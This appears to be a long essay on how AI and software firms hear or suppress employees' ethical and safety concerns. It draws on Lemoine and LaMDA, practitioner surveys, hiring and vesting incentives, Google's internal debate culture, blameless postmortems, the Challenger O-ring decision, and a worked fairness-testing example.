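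Lemoine's main claim, that LaMDA was sentient, would have failed even if his name had been hidden, because the starting figure of 5% varies with the subject. Few experts in 2022 would have put the chance that LaMDA was sentient anywhere near 5%. But a tester who looks for bias in a model trained on internet text will usually find some. A reviewer who gave all of Lemoine's reports the same level of trust would therefore have trusted his claim about sentience too much and his reports of stereotypes far too little.

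## Who is hired, and how much they depend on the job

Lemoine thought LaMDA contained stereotypes because the engineers who built it had led too sheltered lives to notice them. If he was right, Google could learn of more problems by hiring people with different backgrounds. Hiring may also matter because firms tend to choose applicants who resemble or agree with their current employees, and because the terms they offer make losing the job far more harmful to some engineers than to others.

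### Whether LaMDA's builders were blind to its faults

Lemoine gave his view in Business Insider's *An engineer who was fired by Google says its AI chatbot is 'pretty racist'* (2022). Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. A system like LaMDA can harm people who are poor, who belong to communities of colour or who live in developing countries.
2. People who have never lived like that tend not to notice such harm.
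3. LaMDA's builders had never lived like that.
4. Therefore they did not notice it.

People who have experienced a harm may be more likely to notice it. One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had objected to rounding map coordinates for flood insurance, and he had lost belongings in a flood himself. But Lemoine found LaMDA's stereotypes by changing one detail of a prompt at a time, which any tester can do. Experience probably helps most in choosing which details to change, because a tester who has never thought about caste is unlikely to vary it.

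The claim about the builders' lives is the weakest part. Lemoine offered no figures on LaMDA's team, and "never" is a strong claim about Silicon Valley, where about 40% of technology workers come from other countries, according to Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). Many of these workers may have had comfortable childhoods, but it would be surprising if nobody who worked on LaMDA had lived in a developing country. The conclusion also conflicts with Lemoine's own account, in which the safety team was already worried about bias and asked for his help because it was short of staff, which is easier to fix than a failure to notice bias.

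Lemoine also blamed LaMDA's training text. He said it lacked material from many communities and cultures, and he thought Google had a duty to collect that material. Even a more varied team would have produced a model with much the same stereotypes if it had used the same text, though it might have caught more of them before release.

### Which groups raise concerns

For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, researchers in the Netherlands surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They recruited about 150 people in August 2024 without regard to background, then added 68 more in January 2025 by looking for women, people of colour and people from the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).

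Of the 217 respondents, 123 (57%) said that their employer's software had ethical issues, and the researchers asked this group what they had done about those issues. Women were more likely than men to tell senior colleagues what they thought and to feel that the firm valued their opinions. Chance alone would produce gaps this large in fewer than one in 100 such surveys. Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to feel valued and to say that their input had changed the product. Women also reported ethical issues more often than men. The abstract makes the same claim for people of colour and disabled people, but the paper's list of statistically significant differences in reported issues includes neither race nor disability.

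Research on silence would predict the reverse, since groups with less power should speak up less and gain less when they do. Geography is the most likely explanation. The sample included 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, and 72 respondents were South African. Therefore, comparing women with men, or Black respondents with white ones, largely means comparing South African workplaces with European and American ones. Among combinations of characteristics, the greatest difference was between white men from the Global North and Black women from the Global South.

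The researchers suggest that South African firms listen better because of ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility, and a tradition of corporate governance that considers employees and communities as well as shareholders. Women and Black respondents also recalled more discussion of ethics when they first joined, which also suggests that the employer matters. But Black women in Johannesburg belong to their country's racial majority, unlike those at Google's headquarters. Separating the effects of the person and the workplace would require comparing colleagues at the same firm, and these respondents came from more than 100 companies, with about two from each.

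Miklian and Hoelscher's survey of 421 developers, which IT Brew reported, counts against a strong version of Lemoine's argument because it found no particular differences between men and women. A research firm conducted the survey by smartphone in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024, and about 60% of the respondents worked at firms with more than 1,000 employees. However, the sample was not random and was about 78% male, so it included about 90 women at most. With so few women, a gap of up to ten percentage points in willingness to build a freedom-restricting feature could easily have been chance.

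Political interest seemed to matter more than whether someone was liberal or conservative. About 80% of both groups reported ethical dilemmas. But more than half of centrists were neutral or unsure about whether technology influences democracy, compared with fewer than 20% of people who leaned left or right.

Other research does find differences between groups. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* cites a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which women and Black respondents prioritized responsible AI more than others did, and AI practitioners prioritized it less than the general public did. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) concluded that AI developers' values differ significantly from the public's, though they call the existing research "limited and often contradictory". So AI firms probably employ people who worry less than average about some harms. These findings don't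 make sex or race a good way to find people who worry more, because psychological attributes correlate only weakly with demographic ones, as Jackson and Chung (2008) point out in *The People Make the Place Complicated*. A firm that wants employees who will notice a particular harm would learn more by asking applicants about that harm.

### Hiring people who resemble the staff

*Culture fit* is how closely a job candidate resembles existing staff in values, background or manner, when an employer treats this as a reason to hire. The best-known study of it, Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), covers employers outside technology. Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite investment banks, law firms and consultancies, and observed a hiring committee from the inside. Employers wanted competent candidates who also shared their leisure pursuits, experiences and self-presentation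 style, and they often gave this similarity more weight than productivity alone.

The way these firms recruited made this easy. Most applicants came from a short list of prestigious universities, so their degrees hardly distinguished them. The interviewers were bankers, lawyers and consultants with little training in interviewing, who might later work closely with the person they chose. First-round interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes, and committees typically gave interviews more weight than résumés when making final offers.

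Rivera's findings may apply less to software engineers, whose interviews usually include programming problems. Among the firms Rivera studied, law firms relied on informal conversation, while consultancies also gave candidates a business problem to talk through for 20 to 30 minutes. Her findings probably apply most closely to the conversational parts of hiring at a technology firm, such as an interview about "culture" or lunch with the team. Since she studied who got the job, her evidence cannot show whether people who fit in are slower to object later.

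The psychologist Benjamin Schneider's 1987 *attraction-selection-attrition* model describes how such choices change an organisation over time. As Jackson and Chung explain, people apply to organisations whose members seem like themselves, organisations select applicants who resemble existing members, and recruits who don't fit leave. The staff therefore grow more alike in personality and interests, even if nobody intends it. Schneider expected this to harm organisations eventually by making them inward-looking and slow to change.

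Departures alone can greatly reduce the number of employees with safety concerns, even when hiring is unbiased. In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, 200 doubt that the main product is safe. Each year 20% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the firm fills every vacancy from applicants of whom 20% are doubters. The number of doubters falls to about 144 after five years and eventually settles at about 111. If interviewers also favour applicants who think the product is safe, so that only 10% of recruits are doubters, the number settles at about 53. Without dismissing anyone, the firm has then lost nearly three-quarters of the people most likely to raise a safety concern.

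The evidence for Schneider's model is mixed. In an early test, *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects with job offers from two organisations chose the one they found more attractive. Of the needs the researchers measured, the two groups differed only in their need for achievement, which is weak support for the idea that like attracts like. The test did not cover selection or attrition. Later work gives more support to the prediction that staff become more alike.

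A firm also benefits from having similar employees. Jackson and Chung's review of research on workplace diversity found that mixed workforces can have more conflict, less cohesion and higher turnover, but also more innovation and better strategic decisions. Managers regularly see the conflict but may never learn that it prevented a bad decision.

### Hiring for belief in the mission

AI developers have an unusually strong reason to care about fit, because several of them describe their work as a mission. OpenAI's stated aim is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic presents itself as devoted to safety. People who find a company's public mission foolish or dishonest mostly don't apply, which narrows the pool before any interview. Interviewers can then ask why candidates want the job and what they think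 about the risks of AI. It is hard for outsiders to establish how many otherwise strong candidates a developer turns down because of their answers.

This screening could fill the firm with people who care about safety and will hold its leaders to their word. The nearest evidence comes from people with a different mission. About 15% of the developers Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed worked on products meant to support democracy, such as online voting or fact-checking. Of these, 68% said they had seen their product unintentionally undermine the ideals it was supposed to serve. People who believe in a purpose, or at least work for one, can evidently see when their work is failing it. But these developers did not report less ethical pressure than others.

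Shared belief may also make employees trust their leaders too readily. Someone who joins because the firm seems more responsible than its rivals can answer most worries about a release by reasoning that a less careful company would otherwise get there first. In the same survey, 81% of developers said that the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced their products "a great deal" or "a fair amount". At AI companies this influence can be direct. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Qureshi summarises an interview in which Sun, a journalist, said that the convictions of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about mass surveillance and authoritarian governments become company policy. Employees who joined because they share those convictions will be quick to notice a breach of them, but much less able to notice if the convictions are mistaken.

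Both effects can occur in the same person, and which is stronger probably depends on what the interviewers reward. According to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Rivera's business school, she thinks that hiring for shared values can improve retention and productivity, but that most hiring managers instead look for people with their own background and interests. A question about AI risk could select for either, because the answer may show that a candidate cares about safety or only that the candidate has read the same blogs as the interviewer. Asking what would make the candidate oppose a release would be more informative.

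Screening has not made the industry uniform. Sun described people building frontier AI because they are optimistic for humanity, believe the technology is inevitable, fear ending up in a permanent underclass, or even hope to create humanity's successor. This is one journalist's impression of the San Francisco scene, and it doesn't compare companies. Choosing between the two views of mission-based hiring would require knowing whether the strongest believers at a given developer raise more or fewer concerns than their colleagues, which the general surveys of software engineers don't show.

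### What an employee stands to lose

Any engineer who objects has to consider what happens if the objection goes badly. Widder and colleagues collected some of the most detailed accounts of this. Their survey ran for 87 days from May to August 2022, and they advertised it on Twitter, on message boards, at a developers' meetup and on the blog of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers. The 115 respondents had an average of 17 years' programming experience. Eighty identified as male and 10 as female, and 35 worked at firms with at least 1,000 employees.

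In the accounts the researchers collected, people who depended less on their salary felt freer to object. When asked what had made it harder to act on a concern, one respondent wrote only "Money", and others mentioned supporting a family or needing the job to survive. Those who had found it easier to act mentioned savings, few debts or having nobody else to support. One interviewee no longer needed the salary after receiving a life insurance payment when their father died. The researchers did not report how common each answer was.

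Even a well-paid engineer can be unable to risk losing a job if their visa depends on it. The H-1B, an American visa for skilled workers, requires sponsorship by an employer. The engineer at the payday lender told the researchers that Indians on H-1Bs who lose a job often have to find another within a very short time or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. He would leave a job only if he had another lined up. Such a visa also gives an engineer's concerns less weight, because the manager knows that the engineer cannot easily leave.

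Contractors have less security than permanent staff, and they depend on clients as well as employers. One consultant said that a client's opinion strongly affects future contracts, so if the client asks for something the consultant doesn't want to do, "too bad". Contractors may also see problems that nobody else sees. One survey respondent worried about a plan for contractors to label hundreds of thousands of video clips from home security cameras. Anyone doing that work would learn more about the invasion of privacy than the managers who commissioned it, but would be in a weaker position to complain. Contractors do have some leverage because they can resign. Another interviewee heard that his client had cancelled a project after he resigned from it, and he thought his resignation had made the consulting firm look incapable of managing the work.

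In a small field, one angry manager can hurt an employee's chances of working anywhere else in it. An interviewee in the aid sector had concerns about a job-matching application whose makers were not vetting employers properly, and quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior management. The interviewee also said a director had told them that he could not fire someone under contract, but that the aid sector was small and their career in it was "pretty much over". The organisation's explicit moral purpose, and the interviewee's appeal to it, did not prevent the threat. Specialised experience can also make it hard to leave an industry. A developer of war-fighting simulations wanted to do so but found that his experience appealed mainly to other companies in the same industry.

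Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so a safety researcher who falls out with one has few similar employers to turn to. But these companies compete for scarce skills, which gives some researchers considerable bargaining power. Widder and colleagues' study can't show which effect is stronger, because only one of their 21 interviewees worked for a very large technology company at the time, and he didn't discuss any concerns about it.

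The job market has also changed since they collected their data. In May 2022, Widder wrote in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* that engineers whose concerns went unmet could find other work with at most a short gap in employment or a small pay cut. The article ended with an invitation to take the survey, so some respondents had probably just read his advice. After talking to engineers, he emphasized their constraints more, telling Vice that many had mortgages, children, dependants who needed health insurance, or visas to protect. By February 2026, Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers had "even more fear" of not finding another job. He also thought most were in golden handcuffs, meaning pay too good to risk. Duca had no data, but he is an employer describing his own industry.

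Some of the fear of speaking out is based on experience. Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* reports a survey of 280 software engineers, 116 of whom had reported wrongdoing to their employers. Three-quarters of those 116 said their employers had retaliated, for example by denying them a promotion or a pay rise, though this is the engineers' own account of their employers' motives. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson, 2025) reports that computing students also often worry that speaking up about ethics will get them fired.

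Shares can make the potential loss much larger. Technology firms often pay employees partly in shares that *vest*, or become fully theirs, only if they stay for a certain time. An engineer with $400,000 of shares that vest evenly over four years would give up $300,000 by leaving after one year. If the engineer also lost $50,000 in salary during a three-month job search, the total loss would be $350,000. If the engineer thinks that raising a concern carries a 5% risk of dismissal, the expected cost is $17,500, compared with $2,500 for a colleague on the same salary with no unvested shares. If the company's value triples, the unvested shares are worth $900,000 and the expected cost rises to $47,500.

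Shares also give employees a stake in the decision they might want to question, because a delay to an important product could lower the price. But an employee whose shares have already vested, and who can sell them, may be rich enough not to need the job at all. Large fortunes at AI developers could therefore produce some unusually cautious employees and some unusually free ones. This follows from the incentives, and it needs testing against what employees with different amounts of unvested stock have actually said and done. (Some firms have also used exit contracts to put vested shares at risk.)

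### Staff without authority

Better hiring may achieve little if the new employees have no power. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees worked on a virtual reality product and noticed that it might exclude people. She suggested offering a range of skin colours and letting people operate it with one hand, as a well-known competitor did, and cited academic papers in support. She was told that "nobody asked for it". The engineer who had lived through a flood also objected without success. In both cases the firm had someone who noticed the problem and spoke up, and changing the mix of people hired can't provide more than that.

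In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) argues that common AI ethics practices, such as model cards (standard summaries of a model's uses and test results), give quantified evidence more authority and so make lived experience seem less legitimate. A firm might then hire someone partly for their lived experience but ignore the concerns they draw from it because they have no measurements to support them.

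The objection is strong against hiring a few unusual junior staff and expecting the firm to change, but weaker against hiring or promoting such people into senior posts, where they can make decisions as well as notice problems. Lemoine told Business Insider that "a dozen people behind closed doors" were deciding what LaMDA should believe about religion and politics. If that was accurate, the choice of those twelve mattered far more than the make-up of Google's engineering staff. Still, no twelve people could represent everyone the system would affect, and Lemoine himself concluded that the public should be involved.

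Authority also affects how much employees say. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, respondents who gave their views to senior colleagues more often also tended to say that those views influenced the product (a correlation of 0.585). Speaking up more often may give employees more influence, or they may keep speaking up because they see results. If the second is even partly true, people who notice problems will gradually stop raising them when the firm that hired them ignores what they say.

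### Whether hiring safety researchers quietens them

AI developers employ many of the people who might otherwise criticise them from outside. A safety researcher who joins a developer can examine unreleased models, talk to the engineers who built them and raise a concern before the public is exposed to any risk. Outsiders usually have less access and less time. But the researcher also has a salary, shares, colleagues and a duty of confidentiality, all of which are reasons to be careful about what they say in public. Lemoine thought the arrangement mostly served the company, and called AI ethics at Google a "fig leaf" that let the company say it had tried.

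Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell supports parts of both views. Their "stochastic parrots" paper showed that they were still critical while employed there, but the company then forced them out. Researchers who join afterwards know that a firm can hire critics and still not tolerate their criticism.

One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees suggested working one's way into a leadership position to change a company, but thought that getting there would mean compromising one's ideals "quite heavily". A safety researcher who gives way on small matters to keep influence for a large one may be making a sensible trade, but risks never judging any matter important enough to use that influence.

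A researcher who stops publishing complaints after joining a developer might be arguing harder than ever in internal meetings, or might have stopped arguing. Counting public criticism before and after researchers join would not distinguish between the two. An investigator would also need internal records showing which concerns the safety staff raised, how often those concerns delayed or changed a release, and whether the staff who objected most stayed as long as those who objected least. Developers hold most of that information, but they could let an outside evaluator examine it without publishing the details of their models.

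## What engineering cultures treat as a problem worth raising

Engineers drop many concerns before any manager has considered them. An engineer who notices something troubling first decides whether it is worth mentioning, and that decision depends on what the team usually discusses. Teams are more willing to hear that their software crashes than that it may make its users lonelier. Even a firm that hires people who notice such problems can teach them within a few months not to mention them.

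### What people hold back in meetings

Researchers rarely get to watch a company team discuss the ethics of its own product, because these discussions involve trade secrets and legal risk. *Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) used a card game to get around this problem and study what gives team members a "license to critique", the freedom to raise objections that the firm's official principles don't list.

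The study had 16 participants in four teams. Two teams came from an American multinational technology company: five researchers and engineers working on AI hardware that observes and helps factory workers, and three people who reviewed the company's products for ethical problems. A third team of four worked at a European media streaming company. The fourth, included for comparison, was made up of four activists who campaigned about policing and prison technology in their city.

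In the game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, one card names an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players respond with cards that add a type of user or an event, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts. They discuss what might happen, and one player picks the winning combination. Each team played for 90 minutes. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the 16 players separately and asked how the conversation differed from their conversations at work.

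The company players described several unwritten rules. One woman said she would want a "significant enough concern" before starting a conversation about it, although her team's job was ethical review. A player at the streaming company said that when someone presents a new technology in a large meeting, the chat fills with thumbs-up emojis, which makes it hard to object. A woman on the factory hardware team had heard that she was "too negative at work", so she was saving her disagreements for the matters she felt most strongly about.

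Engineers sometimes dismissed a possible harm as an edge case that would never happen. Discussions also moved quickly to technical fixes, and one player said that harms nobody could measure "end up not being as easy to solve for". If a problem was big enough to threaten the product, people called it a product question rather than just an ethical one. "Ethical" could therefore come to mean a problem that the firm could ignore without putting the product at risk.

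Saving one's objections for grave matters is polite, but it stops colleagues from combining what they know. Suppose a release has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and three engineers have each noticed a different small sign of it. Any one sign raises the chance to 30%. If everybody waits until a fault is more likely than not, all three stay quiet. But one sign multiplies the odds of a fault by about 3.9 (from 1:9 to 3:7), and a second independent sign multiplies them by 3.9 again, which brings the chance to about 62%. With all three signs it is about 86%. The team has excellent grounds for stopping the release, and none of its members knows it. (If the three have really noticed the same thing in different forms, the signs aren't independent and the chance is lower.)

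People spoke more freely during the game. The "random crashes" card prompted a player on the hardware team to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator, which he had never mentioned even though they often discussed safety. But players said they could speak openly because nothing was at stake, and that people became defensive when discussing their own projects. Widder and colleagues concluded that games were unlikely to change products directly, though they might help employees find allies. This modest conclusion is easier to believe because one of the researchers had helped design the game.

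Three company teams are too few to represent the industry. All three already discussed AI ethics, and many other teams had been reluctant to give the researchers access, so the teams that took part were probably more comfortable with criticism than most. The study also can't show how often the things people held back would have mattered.

### Deadlines, metrics and promotion

Interviews that Rakova and colleagues held at 19 organisations in late 2019 suggest where some of these rules come from. Product teams measured clicks, new users and lost customers. People doing responsible-AI work had to describe its value in the same terms, which is awkward when success means that something bad didn't happen. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. Short development schedules also pushed teams towards goals they could reach and measure quickly. Eleven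 of the 26 interviewees volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs, and volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

The prospect of bad publicity got attention. Some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out. One sent screenshots of a system's worst results to influential colleagues. In several cases, the firm created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Interviewees said it helped when staff could escalate a problem to management, when an internal board reviewed such matters, and when the firm rewarded people for raising awareness. The researchers found many interviewees through other interviewees, so the group may have shared a view of what was wrong.

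These interviews took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and some of what they describe has changed. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. The earlier studies mostly describe individual enthusiasts who improvised, while those since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, established tests for unfairness and oversight boards. At some firms, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

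Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that firms give responsible-AI work low priority compared with other AI development, and papers from 2024 and 2025 still report this. Practitioners told researchers that short deadlines left time for only superficial bias checks. The count includes any paper that mentions the problem, so it doesn't show how many firms have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Still, the complaint has persisted through six years of new job titles and policies, so awareness of responsible AI has probably risen faster than the priority firms give it.

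Practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also described cultures that put speed, scale and measurable performance ahead of ethical reflection. The study borrows the term *bounded ethical rationality* for the way deadlines and targets narrow people's moral reasoning. An engineer with two days left may never think about privacy, even without having decided that it is unimportant. Protecting people who speak up doesn't solve this problem, because engineers first need time to think about such concerns.

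Engineers often think they have to convince the product manager, who sets the team's priorities. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the US, Britain and Canada. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" meant was a challenge for them or their team.

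The product managers did not think they had the authority others attributed to them. They saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and some at larger firms assumed another team had already checked for harm. An engineer may therefore wait for the product manager to object, while the product manager relies on an ethics team that has never seen the feature. One player in the card game said ethics wasn't his job because a specialist committee and a designated colleague dealt with it. Distance between teams makes this problem worse. When Google decided in 2026 to move its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported fears that the team would lose access and independence.

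Most of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed did something about responsibility, but usually something that took little effort. About 47% took steps to protect private data, and only 14% did adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The odds of adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the firm had a policy on generative AI. Multiplying the odds by 14 would take a practice from 10% of respondents to about 61%, which is about six times as many people, not 14. The policy may not be the cause, since firms that write policies probably also employ more people who can do the testing. The interviews offer a more direct reason to think that leaders matter. One product manager said that when leaders expect care, it "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about".

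### Open argument at Google

Google used to encourage far more internal argument than most large companies. Fortune (2019) reported that the company opened nearly all its internal documents to staff, including strategic plans and candid evaluations of projects, though not users' data. The idea came from open-source software, whose developers let anyone read the code. At a regular company-wide meeting called TGIF, employees voted on questions and put them directly to executives, according to 9to5Google's *Google moving away from weekly ‘TGIF’ company-wide meetings following leaks* (2019).

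This openness should help people notice problems, because engineers can spot faults in another team's product. Voting on questions also protects the person asking, since executives can see that many others want an answer.

Google narrowed the tradition in 2019, after a year of staff protests. In August it published guidelines against "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story", according to *Google Cracks Down on Internal Political Debates* (Morris, 2019). *Google Doesn't Want Staff Debating Politics at Work Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2019) reported that the company was also appointing moderators and building a tool for flagging internal posts. In November Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced that TGIF meetings would become monthly and focus on products and business strategy. In an email that NDTV quoted, he said the meeting was "not working in its current form" and complained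 of a "coordinated effort" to share its discussions outside the company.

Pichai had a point about leaks, because executives give more guarded answers when they expect to read them in the press. The August guidelines also left room for concerns about products. They affirmed that employees could "respectfully question and debate the company's activities", but warned them not to assume they had the full story. The line between politics and the company's activities is hard to find, though, when the subject is AI. Selling image recognition to a border agency would be a political issue, a news story and a business decision. An employee who isn't sure which rule applies has a reason to say nothing, and a colleague who dislikes a post can now report it with a button.

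Even at its most open, Google could welcome an argument and then ignore it. Employees could ask questions at TGIF meetings, but the executives who answered did not have to reconsider anything. Regular debate can even make a concern easier to dismiss, because management can say that everyone has had a chance to speak. Internal opposition sometimes succeeded. Google abandoned Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after substantial resistance from its staff, who by then were doing much more than asking questions at meetings. Lemoine later put his case for LaMDA's sentience to one of the company's most senior executives, but this did not change the outcome.

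A writer who joined Google in 2015 argued in Big Technology that "once acceptable questions can't be asked" at the company, and blamed its culture for faults in its AI model Gemini. One person's impression can't establish that link, and Google also released faulty products when it was more open. A better measure of whether debate works is how often it changes a decision or at least produces a reasoned reply, but no public record shows this for either period. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that by November 2026, Google DeepMind employees in London were frustrated about legal limits on what they could say in public.

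### Blameless reviews and the right to stop a release

Software companies already have good ways of learning about some kinds of fault. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes the *blameless postmortem*, in which engineers write up what happened in a serious outage, why it happened, and what the team will change. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. If someone wiped a database with one mistyped command, the engineers ask why a single command could do that, and add a confirmation step or a better backup. The reasoning is the same as for psychological safety.

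Teams also agree in advance on what triggers a review, such as a certain amount of downtime or any loss of data. This avoids the problem the card players described, because nobody has to judge whether an issue is significant enough to raise.

The method suits outages because everyone can tell when a service has stopped working, whereas a model that treats some users unfairly keeps running. A firm could also define triggers for reviewing unfair treatment, such as a confirmed complaint of discrimination. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which practitioners collect users' reports of AI failures in internal databases. But if executives knew of a risk and released the product anyway, a blameless review will overlook the main cause, because it is based on the assumption that everyone acted sensibly.

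Some workplaces let staff stop production before anything has gone badly wrong. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a defect can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if the team can't solve the problem quickly. Google's handbook describes a numerical version for software, the *error budget*. A service meant to work 99.9% of the time is allowed to fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has failed for that long, the team stops releasing new features until the service is reliable again. An engineer doesn't need courage or seniority to invoke the rule, and developers who want to release features have their own reason to prevent failures.

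The veto from Rakova and colleagues' workshop would go further, because even individual employees could use it and nobody could overrule it. It would get concerns heard, but many concerns are mistaken. If any one of a thousand employees could permanently stop a product, very few products would reach the public, even beneficial ones. A temporary stop seems better. Any engineer could call one, and a reviewer from outside the product team could lift it only by giving written reasons.

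### How exceptions came to seem normal at NASA

A procedure for stopping a launch can fail if people have gradually become used to the danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. NASA managers disputed this, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

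In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers had gradually come to accept damage to the shuttle's O-rings. She rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, although the design was not supposed to allow any damage. Engineers investigated, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. That decision became a precedent when damage occurred on later flights. As the damage got worse, the engineers widened the range they considered acceptable, following the proper procedures and citing tests and calculations each time. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to regard as normal what its own standards once defined as a fault.

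The same thing could happen to an AI developer's release limits without anyone being reckless. Suppose a model may give dangerous answers to no more than 5% of a set of test questions. A new version scores 6%, and the team allows it because the excess is small and the deadline is close. If the team then accepts each new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the last, the fifth exception could let through a model that scores 10%, double the original limit, without anyone having approved a doubling. Comparing every version with the original limit and showing reviewers all earlier exceptions would make the drift obvious.

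The demand for numbers also worked against Thiokol's engineers. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that when asked to quantify his concern, he could say only that launching in such cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Vaughan argued that NASA's engineering culture gave little weight to this sort of judgement. The agency normally expected contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

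Data from earlier flights would have supported the engineers' warning before the Challenger launch. The presidential commission later compared all those flights by temperature and found heat damage to the O-rings on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 at 63°F or colder. The discussion before the launch had concentrated on flights with damage, and some of those had been warm, which hid the pattern. Asking for evidence was reasonable, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of a ready calculation as a reason to launch.

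### The same worry as an objection and as a test

An engineer who objects to an AI product on moral grounds often faces the same demand for a number. For example, a firm might sell software that scores recorded job interviews and rejects the weakest applicants. An engineer there tells the product manager that it is wrong for software to reject people because of how they speak, especially when they can't contest the decision and will never learn the reason for it. The conversation ends when the manager replies, with some justification, that human recruiters are prejudiced too, that customers want the product, and that the release is in three weeks.

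The engineer then tests the software on recordings from 1,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters have judged to be well qualified. Half are native English speakers. The software rejects 60 of the 500 native speakers (12%) and 110 of the 500 others (22%). The firm's release rules allow a gap of no more than 5 percentage points, so the software fails. If it treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

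The firm can now treat the concern like any other defect. The manager can't call it an edge case, someone is responsible for fixing it, and the firm can repeat the test on every later version. It also matters much less who raised it. The test could also have shown that the engineer was wrong. If the software had rejected 12% of both groups, the complaint about accents would have been much weaker, and the firm would have been right to say so.

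Passing the test is another matter. The developers might improve the software's understanding of accents, or they might simply make it stricter with native speakers:

| Version | Native speakers rejected | Others rejected | Gap | Qualified applicants rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 (12%) | 110 (22%) | 10 points | 170 | Fail |
| Better with accents | 60 (12%) | 75 (15%) | 3 points | 135 | Pass |
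| Stricter with native speakers | 100 (20%) | 110 (22%) | 2 points | 210 | Pass |

The third version has the smallest gap but rejects more qualified people than the other versions do. A second test that limits total rejections would catch this. But half of the original objection was that applicants couldn't learn why the software rejected them or challenge the decision, and no version changes that. *Power and Play* cites a satirical paper with an extreme example of the same problem, a system that meets the usual standards of fairness, accountability and transparency but would "turn the elderly into high-nutrient slurry".

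Whoever set the 5-point limit also made a moral judgement about how much unequal treatment was tolerable. Once the figure is in the release rules, it looks like a technical specification and people seldom argue about it. Teams can also make mistakes when choosing which measures to use. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some and used them to justify their model.

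AI ethics toolkits tend to favour the parts of an objection that can be tested. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examined 27 toolkits and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, even when they also called for wider consultation. Few explained how to deal with differences of power inside a firm, so an engineer could follow such a toolkit fully and still not know what to do when a manager doesn't want the result.

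Testing also takes data, time and access to the system, so employees who lack them may have a sound concern but no measurements to support it. Some concerns, such as whether widespread use of a product will gradually change how people treat one another, may be impossible to test adequately before release. If a firm accepts only failing tests as evidence of a problem, it will hear least about the harms that are hardest to measure, however serious they are.

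The engineer in the example claimed both that the software treats some speakers worse and that the firm owes applicants a reason and a chance to reply. Engineers can test the first claim, but the second needs a decision from someone with authority over how the firm sells the product. That person could, for instance, require customers to offer every rejected applicant a human review. The engineer would do well to file the claims separately, so that the product manager can't close the second when the software passes the test for the first.

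## The standing of the person who objects

A failed test counts the same whoever ran it, but most concerns come without one, so listeners have to decide how far to trust the speaker. A person's *standing* is the degree to which colleagues and managers treat them as competent to judge a given matter and entitled to raise it. Someone can be seen as competent but not entitled, or the reverse. Colleagues may accept that a model's designer could tell whether it discriminates but think ethics is someone else's job, or they may agree that an ethics worker is entitled to raise the matter but doubt that the worker understands the model.

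### Where standing comes from

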